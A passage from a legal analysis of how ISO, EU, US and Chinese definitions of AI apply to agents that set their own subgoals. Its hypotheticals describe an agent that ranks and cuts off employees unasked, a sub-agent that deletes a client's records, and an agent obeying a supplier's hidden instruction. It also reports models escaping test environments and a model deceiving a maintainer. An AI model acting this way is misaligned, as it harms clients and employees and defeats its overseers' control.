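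ISO also defines planning, as putting actions together into a workflow "aiming at reaching a specified goal", and this fits most subgoals well. When the warehouse's agent switched off the compressors, it was planning a way to reach the manager's goal of a smaller electricity bill, and that goal did not change. In ISO's vocabulary the agent was automated and its objective was human-defined. A system that abandoned that goal for one of its own would be autonomous, but it is hard to see how it could then satisfy the same standard's definition of an AI system. The agent that obeys a supplier's hidden instruction fits neither description, because its goal has changed through outside intervention.

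ISO and IEC have begun to amend the standard but have so far left this definition unchanged. ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2025), a draft amendment on generative AI, was open for voting from August to November 2025. It adds terms such as "large language model", "foundation model" and "prompt", but none for agents. It defines a generative AI system as an AI system that aims to produce new content, so the human-defined clause applies to generative AI too. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (2024), the committee in charge, had aimed to publish the amendment by 26 October 2026, and the European listing forecasts 17 March 2027. A second amendment is under way and could still change the definition, since its entry in DIN's *Information technology*, a listing by the German standards institute, does not give its subject.

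### Why the wording of a standard matters to regulators

An ISO standard acquires legal force only when a statute, a regulation or a contract refers to it, and its definitions then apply along with its requirements. According to a note to reviewers on the cover of the draft amendment, national regulations may one day refer to the text. Members of the World Trade Organization have also agreed to use international standards as a basis for their technical regulations on products, unless a standard would be ineffective or inappropriate for the purpose.

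The catalog entry for ISO/IEC (2022) lists identical versions of the standard in Japan, Australia, India, Brazil and several European countries, and a Chinese national standard also follows the ISO definition. Drafters of other standards can build on this vocabulary, and companies and their auditors then work from those standards.

Europe therefore has two definitions in use. The AI Act has the newer clause on objectives, and the European version of the standard has the older one. The Act prevails where they conflict. A company that used the standard to list its AI systems could leave out a purchasing agent because no person had defined the agent's objectives, even though the Act might well apply to it.

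## The European Union's definition

Article 3(1) of the AI Act, which defines an AI system, combines wording from the OECD's two texts. Its wording on objectives and inference comes from 2023, but it keeps the phrase "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" from 2019. "Designed", which the OECD removed, is the only word in the definition indicating that people make these systems. The definition omits the clause about human-defined objectives. The European Commission, the EU's executive, included that clause in its 2021 proposal for the Act, which may be why Sun and colleagues, drawing on a 2024 article, describe the Act as requiring human-defined objectives.

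### The seven elements

The definition has applied since February 2025. The Act required the European Commission to explain it, and the *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), published that July, divide it into seven elements. The firm's cost-cutting agent has all seven.

| Element | Wording of Article 3(1) | The firm's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | "a machine-based system" | It is software |
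| Autonomy | "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" | It canceled subscriptions without a person directing each step |
| Adaptiveness | "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment" | Optional, so it doesn't matter whether the agent learns during use |
| Objectives | "for explicit or implicit objectives" | It had the manager's target and several aims of its own |
| Inference | "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" | It worked out which licenses and volumes to remove |
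| Outputs | "such as predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions" | It decided to delete a volume |
| Influence | "can influence physical or virtual environments" | The client's records disappeared |

A system can meet the definition without showing every element of it all the time. The Commission separates the phase in which developers build a system from the phase in which people use it, and an element may appear in only one of them. It also warns against applying the definition mechanically and declines to list every system that falls inside or outside it.

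The Commission's guidelines are not binding. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative interpretation, so a company that disagrees with the Commission can argue for its own reading in court. Regulators still use the guidelines. AKOS, the Slovenian communications regulator, refers providers to both Article 3(1) and the guidelines when explaining what counts as an AI system.

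The Commission treats inference as the element that separates AI from other software. Recital 12, a paragraph of the Act's preamble, excludes systems that run on rules "defined solely by natural persons." A timer that an engineer set to switch off the warehouse's compressors at five o'clock is not AI, while the agent that worked out those hours from electricity prices is. Human authorship has nearly the opposite effect under the ISO standard, which requires an AI system to have human-defined objectives. Agents fall well outside the Act's exclusion because they choose most of their steps themselves.

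The line between AI and other software is less clear for older programs. The Commission excludes a chess program that searches ahead and scores positions by fixed rules of thumb. That description closely resembles Deep Blue, which the OECD gives as an example of a system covered by its own definition. Yet the Commission also lists "search and optimisation methods" among the techniques that make a system AI. It excludes physics-based weather simulations that use machine learning only to run faster, so it shares some of Mitchell's doubts about calling weather programs AI.

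### How much autonomy the definition requires

The Act's definition requires very little autonomy. Recital 12 refers to "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement", and the Commission takes this to exclude only systems that people operate by hand throughout. A system meets the requirement even if a person has to supply every input, as long as it produces an output that nobody controlled manually or specified exactly. An agent that waits for approval before each step would meet it, since the agent writes the proposals itself.

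Under the Act, autonomy concerns how a system works, not who chose its aims. ISO calls a system autonomous if it can change its own goal, whereas the Commission's threshold is low enough to include an email spam filter. An agent that sets its own subgoals is therefore autonomous under the Act for the same reason as a spam filter. The degree of autonomy matters more once a system is in scope. The Commission notes that systems working with little or no human intervention in high-risk areas may create additional risks, and it tells providers to consider this when planning human oversight.

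Scholars disagree about whether "varying levels" of autonomy describes agents well. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) finds that it does, because some agents need a person to confirm every action and others need no confirmation. *Mind the Gap* calls this description a "profound mechanical misunderstanding" and argues that the autonomy of agents is not a level or a slider. That may be a fair criticism of the engineering, but it has little effect on whether the Act covers agents. The Act doesn't require a system to have a particular level of autonomy, and even *Mind the Gap* accepts that the Act's "catch-all definitions" include agents.

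### Explicit and implicit objectives

The Commission defines explicit objectives as clearly stated goals that are "directly encoded by the developer", such as a cost to minimize or a reward to accumulate. Implicit objectives are unstated goals that "may be deduced from the behaviour or underlying assumptions of the system." They can arise from training data or from "the interaction of the AI system with its environment."

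Those last words matter most for agents because they allow an objective to appear during use. The firm's agent adopted its ranking of employees only after the easy savings had run out. The ranking is an implicit objective in the Commission's sense because it arose from what the agent found in the firm's accounts, not from a developer's code, and anyone could deduce it from the withdrawn licenses and the productivity figures.

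The Commission describes implicit objectives as "not explicitly stated," but the agent may have written the ranking into its plan in plain English. The phrase makes most sense if it means "not stated by the developer or the user." Otherwise the same subgoal would be implicit if the agent never wrote it down and would belong to neither category if it did. The manager's instruction is also hard to classify, because it was clear but came from a user, and the Commission mentions only developers as the source of explicit objectives. As with the OECD's list, the gap is in the explanation and not in the definition, so a court is unlikely to exempt an agent from the Act because of it.

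Another, simpler argument for coverage applies however the subgoal is classified. Developers train a language model to predict the next piece of text, which is an objective they encoded. Because an element needs to appear in only one phase, an agent built on such a model meets the fourth element before it receives its first task. Nothing in Article 3(1) suggests that adopting further aims could take the agent outside the definition.

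The Commission describes some language models as creating their own "labels or objectives" from their training data. This is only weak support for counting self-set subgoals as objectives, because "objectives" there means the answers the model tries to predict during training, such as the next word in a sentence. Still, it would be strange to accept objectives that a machine generates in training but not those it generates in use.

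The Commission's account also deals with the supplier's invoice more easily than the OECD's does. If the agent obeyed the hidden instruction, the OECD's account would require tracing the objective back to whoever began the agent's development, while the Commission's requires only that the objective came from the agent's interaction with its environment. A regulator wouldn't have to prove who wrote the instruction, since the agent's behavior would be enough evidence. The drawback, as with the OECD's clause, is that the fourth element excludes almost nothing, since someone could deduce a goal even from a thermostat's behavior. None of this affects the intended purpose, which the provider sets from outside the system.

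### Lagodinsky's questions and the Commission's answers

The guidelines do not mention AI agents as a category. In September 2025 Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, asked the Commission how the Act would regulate agents and whether it planned a dedicated strategy. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *How will AI agents be regulated under AI Act* that he was worried about agents' autonomous operation, their interactions with other systems and their misuse, and pointed to rapid releases by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

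Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, replied with what the Commission called "preliminary observations." *EU Commission’s preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that the reply led people to ask whether agents always qualify as AI systems. Lagodinsky asked the Commission to clarify its position and warned that the definition might not cover agents' autonomous actions.

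This worry has some basis in the wording, because the list of outputs omits "actions", which are what agents mostly produce. But the list begins with "such as", so it is not complete. The Commission's guidelines also describe a decision as a fully automated process that brings about an outcome in the system's surroundings without human intervention. Deleting the storage volume was a decision in this sense, and a recommendation becomes one when software applies it automatically.

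Virkkunen later said that agents are covered "mainly" as general-purpose AI systems, according to MLex's *AI agents covered by EU rules ‘mainly’ as general-purpose AI systems*. These systems are built on a general-purpose model and can serve many purposes. The European Commission gives its fullest answer on the AI Act Service Desk, its website for questions about the law. In *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, it concludes that agents are not a separate category and that the definitions of an AI system and of a general-purpose AI model are "sufficient to cover AI agents."

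However, the Commission hedges the reasoning behind this conclusion. It says an agent will "typically" contain a general-purpose model, and will typically be an AI system because it "will usually have some form of interface", which counts as a component of a system. It adds that it can hardly be more precise, because the law doesn't define "AI agent" and people use the term for different things. It also describes its views as "only preliminary at this stage."

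Commentators have treated the hedge differently. A May 2026 note by the law firm ECIJA, *European Commission confirms that AI brokers are subject to RIA*, reports that the Act fully covers agents. Maiziere (2026), in *Dispatch from Brussels*, written for the British technology trade association techUK, keeps the condition and says agents are covered because they usually have a model and an interface. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, write only that "most" agents can be considered AI systems.

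The hedge covers two doubts. The first is about the word "agent." Companies sell all kinds of software under that name, and a program that only follows a fixed script is not an AI system, however it is marketed. This doubt does not apply to agents that plan their own steps, but the second, about the interface, could.

### An agent with no user interface

The firm's storage sub-agent gets its task from the main agent. It has no screen, and no person types anything to it. If the definition requires an interface for people, the sub-agent that deleted the client's records might not count as an AI system.

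None of the seven elements supports that result. The sub-agent acts without human intervention, has the objective of removing unused volumes, works out from the storage records which volumes are unused, and changes a virtual environment by deleting them. Its input comes from another agent, but Article 3(1) doesn't specify where a system's input must come from.

The interface comes from recital 97, under which a model is not an AI system on its own but becomes one when someone adds further components. A user interface is only one example of such a component. The sub-agent has software that runs the model step by step and a tool that deletes volumes, so it is already more than a model. The channel through which it receives tasks might also count as "some form of interface."

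A bare model that receives and returns text, with nothing built around it, does fall outside the definition of an AI system, though the Act's separate rules for general-purpose models could still apply to its developer. The Commission's 2025 guidelines do not cover the boundary between models and systems, so some cases near it are uncertain. A bare model cannot delete anything. It can act on the firm's storage only after someone has connected it to tools, and it is then difficult to maintain that it is only a model.

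Another way to cover the sub-agent is to treat it and the main agent as one system, which does have an interface, the window in which the manager typed the request. The Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems take this approach. WSGR Data Advisor's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026) reports that the draft classifies, for example, AI agents and the decision-making system they supply with data as a single AI system. This would work well for the firm, which bought both agents as one product, but it would be harder to apply if the main agent hired another company's sub-agent midweek. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act tacitly assumes that people can draw a boundary around a system when they deploy it, and an agent that recruits other agents as it works makes that difficult.

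### The July 2026 transparency guidelines

The best evidence that the European Commission itself does not require an AI system to have a user interface comes from its *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026). Article 50(1) of the Act requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI. The guidelines exclude from this requirement behind-the-scenes calls "between AI systems (including AI agents)" when no person is meant to receive the results.

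The storage sub-agent fits that exclusion closely, and the Commission's wording treats the agents at both ends of such a call as AI systems. The wording also makes being an AI system and interacting with people separate conditions, which would be pointless if every AI system needed an interface for people. These guidelines are not binding either, and the Commission did not write them to settle the definition, but they are hard to reconcile with a strict reading of the service desk's remark about interfaces.

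The same guidelines include a paragraph on agents, which Mishcon de Reya's *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers* (2026) lists among the clarifications in the final version. Article 50(1) covers an agent that can interact with the person instructing it or with other people while it makes bookings, handles correspondence, negotiates contracts or buys things. The agent must disclose that it is artificial and whom it is acting for.

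The Commission recognizes in that paragraph that a provider may not know in advance whom an agent will contact. If the firm's agent had decided to email the client about the old storage volume, its builder could not have foreseen that message. The Commission's solution is for the provider to design the agent to identify itself whenever contact with a person is reasonably likely. This is one of the few places where the Commission has adapted a rule to steps an agent chooses for itself, and it did so without changing the definition.

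The Commission expects the vast majority of systems that meet the Act's definition of an AI system to face no requirements under it. For agents, the service desk points to the ban on harmful manipulation, the transparency rules and, from December 2027 or August 2028, the rules for high-risk systems. It also notes that a model's level of autonomy and use of tools can be decisive when the Commission designates the model as posing systemic risk, which brings further duties for its developer.

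The newest dispute about agents concerns how the Act applies to testing, rather than its definition of AI. After several AI models broke out of test environments and reached real companies' systems, a Commission spokesperson said in September 2026 that the EU already had "everything in place." Experts interviewed in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) were less sure. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, noted that the Act is product legislation, built around placing a product on the market or putting it into service, and that there is no clear consensus on how the Commission's powers apply to models still in testing. The Commission holds that the duties of providers of the most advanced models begin with the large pre-training run, long before release. For AI systems, the Act exempts research and testing before release, but the July guidelines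 explain that this exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. A test that was meant to stay inside a simulation but reached the real internet does not fit easily into either category.

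## Definitions in United States federal and state law

Unlike the AI Act, United States law has no single definition of artificial intelligence. Congress has written two general definitions and never chosen between them, and state legislatures write their own. One federal definition refers to human-defined objectives. The other mentions software agents but does not specify who sets their goals.

### The two federal definitions

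The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, which became law on 1 January 2021, set up a program to coordinate federal work on AI. It defines artificial intelligence, at 15 U.S.C. § 9401(3), as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives" and so influence real or virtual environments. Congress added a sentence, absent from the OECD's 2019 definition, that describes AI systems as using inputs from machines and people to perceive their surroundings, automatically turning these perceptions into models, and using the models to "formulate options for information or action."

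That sentence fits agents less well than the rest of the definition. A system that formulates options leaves the choice to someone else, but the firm's agent chose to delete the storage volume and then deleted it. The word "decisions" covers this better. A court would probably not exclude the agent on this ground, since an agent has to formulate options before it can pick one.

The other definition, section 238(g) of the defense authorization act for 2019, dates from August 2018. Congress wrote it for one section of the act, on how the Department of Defense should organize its work on AI. A system qualifies if it matches any of five descriptions, two of which closely fit the firm's agent. One covers systems that work in changing, unpredictable conditions "without significant human oversight", as well as systems that learn from experience. The second covers systems built to act rationally,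 such as a robot or "intelligent software agent" that pursues goals by perceiving, planning and acting.

The other three descriptions cover systems that solve tasks requiring human-like abilities such as perception or planning, systems designed to think or act like a human, and techniques, including machine learning, that approximate a cognitive task. Mark Dalton, who analyzes the definition in the handbook by Adams and colleagues, infers that the department chose comprehensiveness over precision. In *Defense Authorization Act Creates New Commission* (2018), the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine similarly wrote that the wording was apparently meant to capture both narrow AI, which does one kind of task, and artificial general intelligence, which could do most intellectual tasks that people can.

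Section 9401(3) defines AI with the verb "means", and courts usually treat such definitions as complete. Section 238(g) instead uses "includes", which usually introduces examples, so a system that matched none of its five descriptions might still count as AI.

If a manager approved every step that a firm's agent took, it would be doubtful whether the agent worked "without significant human oversight". Section 238(g) would still cover it, because it would still be a software agent that plans and acts to achieve goals. The approvals would not matter under section 9401(3), because the "human-defined" clause concerns objectives, not supervision.

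Walker considers the 2020 act's definition better than the 2018 one in most respects. He approves of Congress dropping phrases that compare machines with people, such as "act like a human". He also sees the removal of "without significant human oversight" as a first step toward covering autonomous systems. That is hard to accept, because those words brought autonomous systems into the 2018 definition, and its other four descriptions did not depend on them. Section 9401(3) of the 2020 act does not mention oversight.

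### How far the 2020 definition has spread

In January 2019 the federal government had no official definition of AI for all its agencies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2019). Walker writes that Congress intended the 2020 act to provide one. But section 9401(3), like section 238(g), applies only to its own part of the law. It applies more widely when another text refers to it.

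Presidents have reused the statutory definition of artificial intelligence most often. In October 2023 President Biden's Executive Order 14110 gave the term "the meaning set forth in 15 U.S.C. 9401(3)" and repeated the statute's wording. The order also defined an "AI system" as any software, hardware or tool that operates "in whole or in part using AI", so one AI component was enough to bring a whole product under the definition. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but his replacement, Executive Order 14179, defined AI by the same reference and so kept the clause on human-defined objectives.

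The Advancing American AI Act of 2022 and the White House budget office's 2025 memorandum M-25-21, which sets rules for federal agencies' own use of AI, still use the 2018 defense definition. Walker calls these references incorrect because he considers the 2018 text outdated, but it may be the more useful definition for agents. If a federal agency bought the firm's cost-cutting agent, the memorandum would apply to it, and nobody would have to determine who had defined its objectives.

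Bills in Congress are just as divided. In Eleanor Tursman's timeline for the handbook, many proposed federal laws use one or both definitions. Two drafts from 2026 show how the choice matters.

Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, released the draft TRUMP AMERICA AI Act in March 2026. Its general definitions use section 9401's definition of AI "except as otherwise provided", and several titles have their own definitions. The clause on human-defined objectives would matter for the title on jobs, which requires publicly traded companies and others to report every quarter how many employees they laid off because AI took over their work. A company that replaced its accounts department with agents would have to count those layoffs only if the agents met the definition.

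Section 9401's requirement that people define a system's objectives would matter less for the duty of care that Blackburn's draft places on chatbot developers, because the draft defines a chatbot without mentioning objectives. Its definition requires, among other things, that a chatbot's responses be "not fully predetermined by the developer or operator". The same product can easily meet both definitions, since a person may decide what a chatbot is for without deciding what it will write.

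Such references can also preserve old wording. In *Jam v. International Finance Corp.* (2019), the Supreme Court explained that a statute citing another by section number normally adopts that section as it stood when the citing statute was enacted. If Congress took Walker's advice and rewrote section 9401(3), earlier laws that cite it by number might keep the human-defined clause until Congress amended each one.

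Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* as a discussion draft on 4 June 2026 to collect comments before formally introducing it. The draft's own definition of AI copies four of the five descriptions in section 238(g). It omits the description of systems designed to act rationally, which includes the term "intelligent software agent".

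The omission probably has little effect. The draft still describes systems that work in unpredictable circumstances without significant human oversight, and systems that solve tasks requiring human-like planning. An agent that sets its own subgoals would almost always match at least one of these descriptions. The draft also keeps the word "includes". Its main duties concern large AI models, which it defines by their numerical parameters and training compute, not by its definition of artificial intelligence.

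The same draft would keep the human-defined clause in section 9401(3), amending that definition only to add the abbreviation "AI". It would also write a new federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation into the 2020 act, where that definition applies. The center would therefore evaluate AI systems under a definition with the human-defined clause, while the rest of the bill would use one without it. The draft would also add a definition of "AI interpretability" next to section 9401(3) and its reference to human-defined objectives. The new definition refers to how a model "forms intermediate reasoning or plans".

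The draft does mention human objectives elsewhere, in its definition of a developer. For the section that limits state laws on AI development, a developer is a person or entity that "determines training or fine-tuning objectives" and carries out or directs the training. (Fine-tuning is further training that adapts an existing model.) This requirement is narrower than the human-defined clause because it concerns the objectives that a company sets while building a model. A subgoal that the model adopts after deployment does not affect whether the requirement is met.

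A federal agency can't easily settle what any of these definitions means. Until 2024, federal courts generally accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear statute, but the Supreme Court ended that practice in its *Loper Bright* decision. In his introduction to the handbook, Nicholas Garcia concludes that Congress now has to get its definitions right in the statute. Congress has not required an agency to explain section 9401(3) in guidelines like the European Commission's. A judge would have to decide what "human-defined" means for an agent with subgoals, probably using only the text and a dictionary.

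### State definitions compared

Walker writes that by November 2025 several states had passed AI laws with definitions in the style of the federal act or the OECD. That description covers both the old and new wording on objectives. The table gives the wording of four states' laws, with Indiana's for contrast.

| Statute | Term defined | Wording on objectives | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 2885 | Artificial intelligence | "explicit or implicit objectives" | In effect since 1 January 2025 |
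| New York State Technology Law 103-e (agency inventory) | Artificial intelligence system | "human-defined objectives" | In effect since 1 July 2025 |
| New York General Business Law 1700 (AI companions) | Artificial intelligence | "human-defined objectives" | In the code since November 2025 |
| New York RAISE Act, 2025 text | Artificial intelligence | "human-defined objectives" | Signed December 2025, repealed 2026 |
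| New York RAISE Act, 2026 text (General Business Law 1420) | Artificial intelligence model | "explicit or implicit objectives" | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Texas HB 149 | Artificial intelligence system | "any explicit or implicit objective" | In effect since 1 January 2026 |
| Colorado SB 24-205 | Artificial intelligence system | "any explicit or implicit objective" | Enacted 2024, replaced May 2026 |
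| Colorado SB 26-189 | Automated decision-making technology | None | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Indiana Code 4-13.1-5-1 | Artificial intelligence | None | In the code in 2026 |

Indiana's definition of AI covers computing technology that can simulate "human learning, reasoning, and deduction" (Counsel Stack, *Artificial intelligence*, 2026, an online copy of the state's code). Whether a system meets this test depends on how closely it resembles a person, regardless of where its aims come from.

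### New York

New York has used both wordings, and from January 2027 both will be in force at once.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act applies to companies that train the largest AI models. The bill that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, the New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), used nearly all of the federal definition of artificial intelligence, including the human-defined clause. Its drafters seem to have taken the wording from Biden's executive order rather than the U.S. Code. The phrase "machine- and human-based inputs" has the order's hyphen after "machine", which the Code lacks, and the bill's definition of an AI model also follows the order closely. Trump had revoked that order before the bill was introduced in March 2025.

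The 2025 text contained a provision that was unusual for a law with the human-defined clause. It required developers to report a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" as a safety incident, but only if the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of mass casualties or enormous financial damage. The provision would have had no purpose unless the legislature expected that a system with human-defined objectives might do things no user had asked for. This is some evidence that the drafters did not think the clause excluded such systems.

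A few months later the legislature replaced the article's entire 2025 text through an amending bill, the New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. The current code, in the New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026), defines an artificial intelligence model as a system that infers, "for explicit or implicit objectives", how to generate outputs. The old text had an effective date of 19 March 2026, according to a copy in Counsel Stack's *Section 1420 Definitions*, and the Senate's website dates the current text 3 April. The RAISE Act's human-defined clause was probably in force for no more than about two weeks, if at all.

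The evidence that this update was deliberate is weak, although it looks deliberate. Apart from the term being defined, the new definition is identical to the one California adopted in 2024. The legislature changed the thresholds, reporting rules and penalties in the same bill, so it may have adopted the new wording on objectives simply as part of that larger revision.

The same rewrite removed the reporting category for behavior that no user requested. The nearest replacement covers a model that uses "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. It applies only outside tests designed to provoke such behavior, and only if the episode shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. It would not cover Mythos 5's behavior in UK AISI's hacking test, because the model deceived a volunteer maintainer, not its developer. New York's new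 definition accommodates self-set subgoals more easily, but the state dropped the provision that referred to them most directly.

The new text also treats "model" and "system" as the same thing, since it defines an AI model as "an engineered or machine-based system". The European Commission distinguishes between them, but the difference has little effect on the RAISE Act, whose duties fall on companies that train the largest models. The builder of the firm's cost-cutting agent bought access to someone else's model, so it would have no duties under the act with either definition.

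New York's law on AI companions, which are systems that simulate a lasting human relationship with a user, still contained the human-defined clause as of May 2026 (New York State Senate, *Section 1700 Definitions*, 2025). It defines generative AI and AI models almost exactly as Biden's order did.

To count as an AI companion, a system must, among other conditions, ask "unprompted or unsolicited emotion-based questions" that go beyond a direct response to the user. The law therefore requires both human-defined objectives and behavior that the user did not request. These conditions are compatible if the operator defined the objectives. For example, an operator might build a companion to keep lonely people talking and let the software decide when to ask someone about their late husband. Asking that question is a subgoal the system sets for itself in pursuit of the operator's objective.

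This law also excludes systems that a business uses solely for internal purposes or employee productivity, as well as systems for customer service. Most business agents are therefore exempt, regardless of how their objectives arose.

New York's inventory law also still had the old clause in November 2025, according to the New York State Senate's text of the law, *Artificial intelligence (AI) inventory*. The law requires the state's technology office to publish a list of the AI systems that state agencies use. It covers only systems that may "directly impact the public", for example through decisions about benefits, jobs or policing.

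The law makes its definition easier to apply by listing what it includes and what it excludes. It includes systems that use large language models, the technology inside most current agents. It excludes basic automation, such as rules with "predefined triggers that automatically initiate predetermined actions," so a state agency's program that sends a reminder thirty days before a license expires is not AI under the law.

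Under the clause and the exclusion, a system must have objectives that people defined, but the law does not cover it if people also determined every step in advance. An agent that receives a goal from an official and works out the steps itself easily meets both conditions. Suppose a benefits office told an agent to clear a backlog of applications, and the agent decided to reject every form with a missing signature. The office's goal would satisfy the human-defined clause, and the exclusion would not apply because the agent chose the rule itself. If the office lists the sub-agent that applied the rule separately, that sub-agent is a harder case because its only objective came from another machine.

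### California and Texas

California enacted AB 2885 in 2024 to give the state one definition of AI, which it inserted into several existing bodies of law, including the education and government codes. AI Law Wiki's *California AB 2885* describes the law as primarily definitional, with no broad enforcement system of its own. Its effect depends on the statutes that use the term. *The Big Long List of U.S. AI Laws* (2026), a catalog by the law firm Taft, lists many of these in California, from rules on chatbots to rules on health insurers.

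The definition covers "an engineered or machine-based system" that can infer from its input, "for explicit or implicit objectives", how to generate outputs that influence physical or virtual environments. The ISO standard uses the word "engineered", and the OECD uses "machine-based". According to a National Law Review article by the law firm Jackson Lewis, the legislature considered the wording broad enough to cover every conceivable use of AI, while the phrase "engineered or machine-based" excludes biological organisms.

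California's definition omits the OECD's list of typical outputs, so the European doubt about whether that list covers actions doesn't apply. Any output that can influence an environment counts, and deleting a storage volume clearly does.

The drafters also brought back the ambiguity about autonomy that the OECD had tried to remove in 2023. California's definition requires a system that "varies in its level of autonomy", and New York copied the phrase. Read literally, it means a single system whose autonomy changes. The firm's agent would pass this literal test if the manager could switch between approving each step and letting it run alone. An agent that always worked without approval might not, though it would be more autonomous. No court is likely to accept that result, and the sensible reading is that AI systems differ in their autonomy.

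Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, HB 149, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its definition of an AI system matches the one Colorado enacted in 2024 and includes the phrase "any explicit or implicit objective." The word "any" makes it even harder to argue that a person must set the objective. However, several of the act's prohibitions apply only when someone develops or deploys a system with the intent to do something forbidden, such as encouraging self-harm. An agent that adopted such an aim on its own would be an AI system under the act, but its developer would not necessarily have broken the law.

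### Colorado's change of approach

Colorado went further than New York and stopped defining AI in its main AI law. Its 2024 act, SB 24-205, had the OECD-style definition that Texas later adopted. According to slides that the Colorado General Assembly published for an AI task force, the definition in Biden's executive order emphasized human actors "slightly more" than this one. That is a fair description of the difference for most software, but whether it is fair for agents depends on how courts read the human-defined clause.

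Colorado's act was challenged in court before anyone could test its definition. Andy Jung of the think tank TechFreedom writes in an article for the Washington Legal Foundation that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued on 9 April 2026 to block the act. Two weeks later, the US Department of Justice joined the case against the state, and Colorado's attorney general agreed the same day to pause enforcement. The court blocked enforcement completely three days later. On 14 May, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189.

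Colorado's new law applies to "automated decision-making technology". Mayer Brown's *Colorado Enacts New ADMT Law Replacing Colorado AI Act* (2026) summarizes the definition as technology that processes personal data and computes an output, such as a score or a ranking, that people or systems use to make or assist a decision about an individual. The definition resembles the "automated decision system" definitions that began with the Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2019. It does not mention objectives, inference or autonomy, so a system can meet it whether a person, a training process or another agent set the system's aims.

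The law's duties apply only when the technology materially influences a "consequential decision", a decision about matters such as a person's job, home, loan, insurance, health care or public benefits. The output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the result. Mayer Brown lists many exclusions from the definition, including calculators, databases, spam filters, and spreadsheets that require human analysis, unless they use machine learning or a large language model.

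The firm's agent meets Colorado's new definition even though the manager never asked it to rank employees by productivity. It used personal data to produce the ranking, which led to decisions about thirty individuals, and nobody has to classify the ranking as an explicit or an implicit objective. But taking away a software license is probably not a consequential decision, so the firm would owe the employees nothing under the law. If the agent had used a similar ranking to choose among job applicants, the law's duties would apply.

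The new law does not cover the deletion of the client's records, because the agent was making a decision about a disk, not a person. The 2024 act defined AI systems more broadly, so the whole agent was an AI system whatever it was doing at the time. But that act's main duties also concerned consequential decisions, so the broader definition would have helped the client little.

One exclusion could make human intentions matter again under the law. The definition leaves out consumer-facing tools that converse in ordinary language, such as chatbots, if nobody has "contracted, advertised, marketed, configured, or intended" them for consequential decisions and a usage policy forbids that use. Suppose a landlord used a general-purpose assistant on its website to answer questions about apartments, and the assistant began on its own to score the people who wrote in and to offer viewings only to those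 with high scores. The scores would affect who got an apartment, but the landlord could argue that nobody had intended the assistant for that purpose. The attorney general can write rules on what it means to materially influence a decision, but in Mayer Brown's summary that power does not expressly extend to this exclusion, so a court may have to decide whether the landlord is right.

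## Definitions in Chinese law and standards

Chinese regulators have attached duties to kinds of service from the start, whereas Colorado did not move its duties from AI systems to one kind of use until 2026. China had no general AI statute in January 2026, according to the law firm commentary *《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法（征求意见稿）》速评* (Jia and Long, 2026). Ministries regulate AI through separate rules for separate services, and none of the rules in the table below defines the technology by its objectives.

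| Text | Status | What it covers or defines | Objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provisions on recommendation algorithms | Binding since March 2022 | Services that use any of five types of algorithm to provide information | Not mentioned |
| Provisions on deep synthesis | Binding since January 2023 | Services that generate or alter text, sound, images or virtual scenes | Not mentioned |
| Interim Measures for generative AI services | Binding since August 2023 | Models and related technology that can generate content | Not mentioned |
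| Interim Measures for human-like interactive services | Binding since July 2026 | Services that imitate a person and offer continuous emotional interaction | Not mentioned |
| GB/T 41867-2022, national terminology standard | Voluntary | Engineered systems that produce outputs | "Defined by humans" |
| Shenzhen AI industry regulation | In force since November 2022 | The simulation, extension or expansion of human intelligence | Not mentioned |
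| Shanghai AI industry regulation | In force since October 2022 | Much the same as Shenzhen | Only "best results" |
| Model AI law, first version (2023) | Scholars' draft, not law | Automated systems with some autonomy | "Particular objectives" |
| Implementation Opinions on agents | Government policy since May 2026 | Systems with five abilities | Not mentioned |

### Binding rules for services

The 2022 provisions list algorithms that generate content, personalize it, rank it, filter search results or make dispatch decisions, such as which courier gets an order. According to Xie, Ren and Zhou's (2026) overview of Chinese AI rules, *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, companies' main duties are to register algorithms that can shape public opinion or mobilize people, to let users turn off personalized recommendations, and not to use shoppers' habits to charge them unreasonably different prices. The deep synthesis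 provisions also impose duties on companies that only supply the technology behind a service.

The 2023 Interim Measures define generative AI technology as models and related technology that can generate content such as text, images, audio or video. A provider is any organization or individual that uses the technology to offer a service, including through a programming interface, so a model developer that sells access to its model is a provider. The measures do not cover companies that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public in China.

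If the firm with the $50,000 bill were in China, the model developer would probably have duties under the 2023 measures. The agent builder might too, depending on whether business customers count as "the public", which the measures don't define. The firm would have none because it uses the agent only internally. These answers would be the same whether the aim of ranking employees came from the manager, the training or the agent itself.

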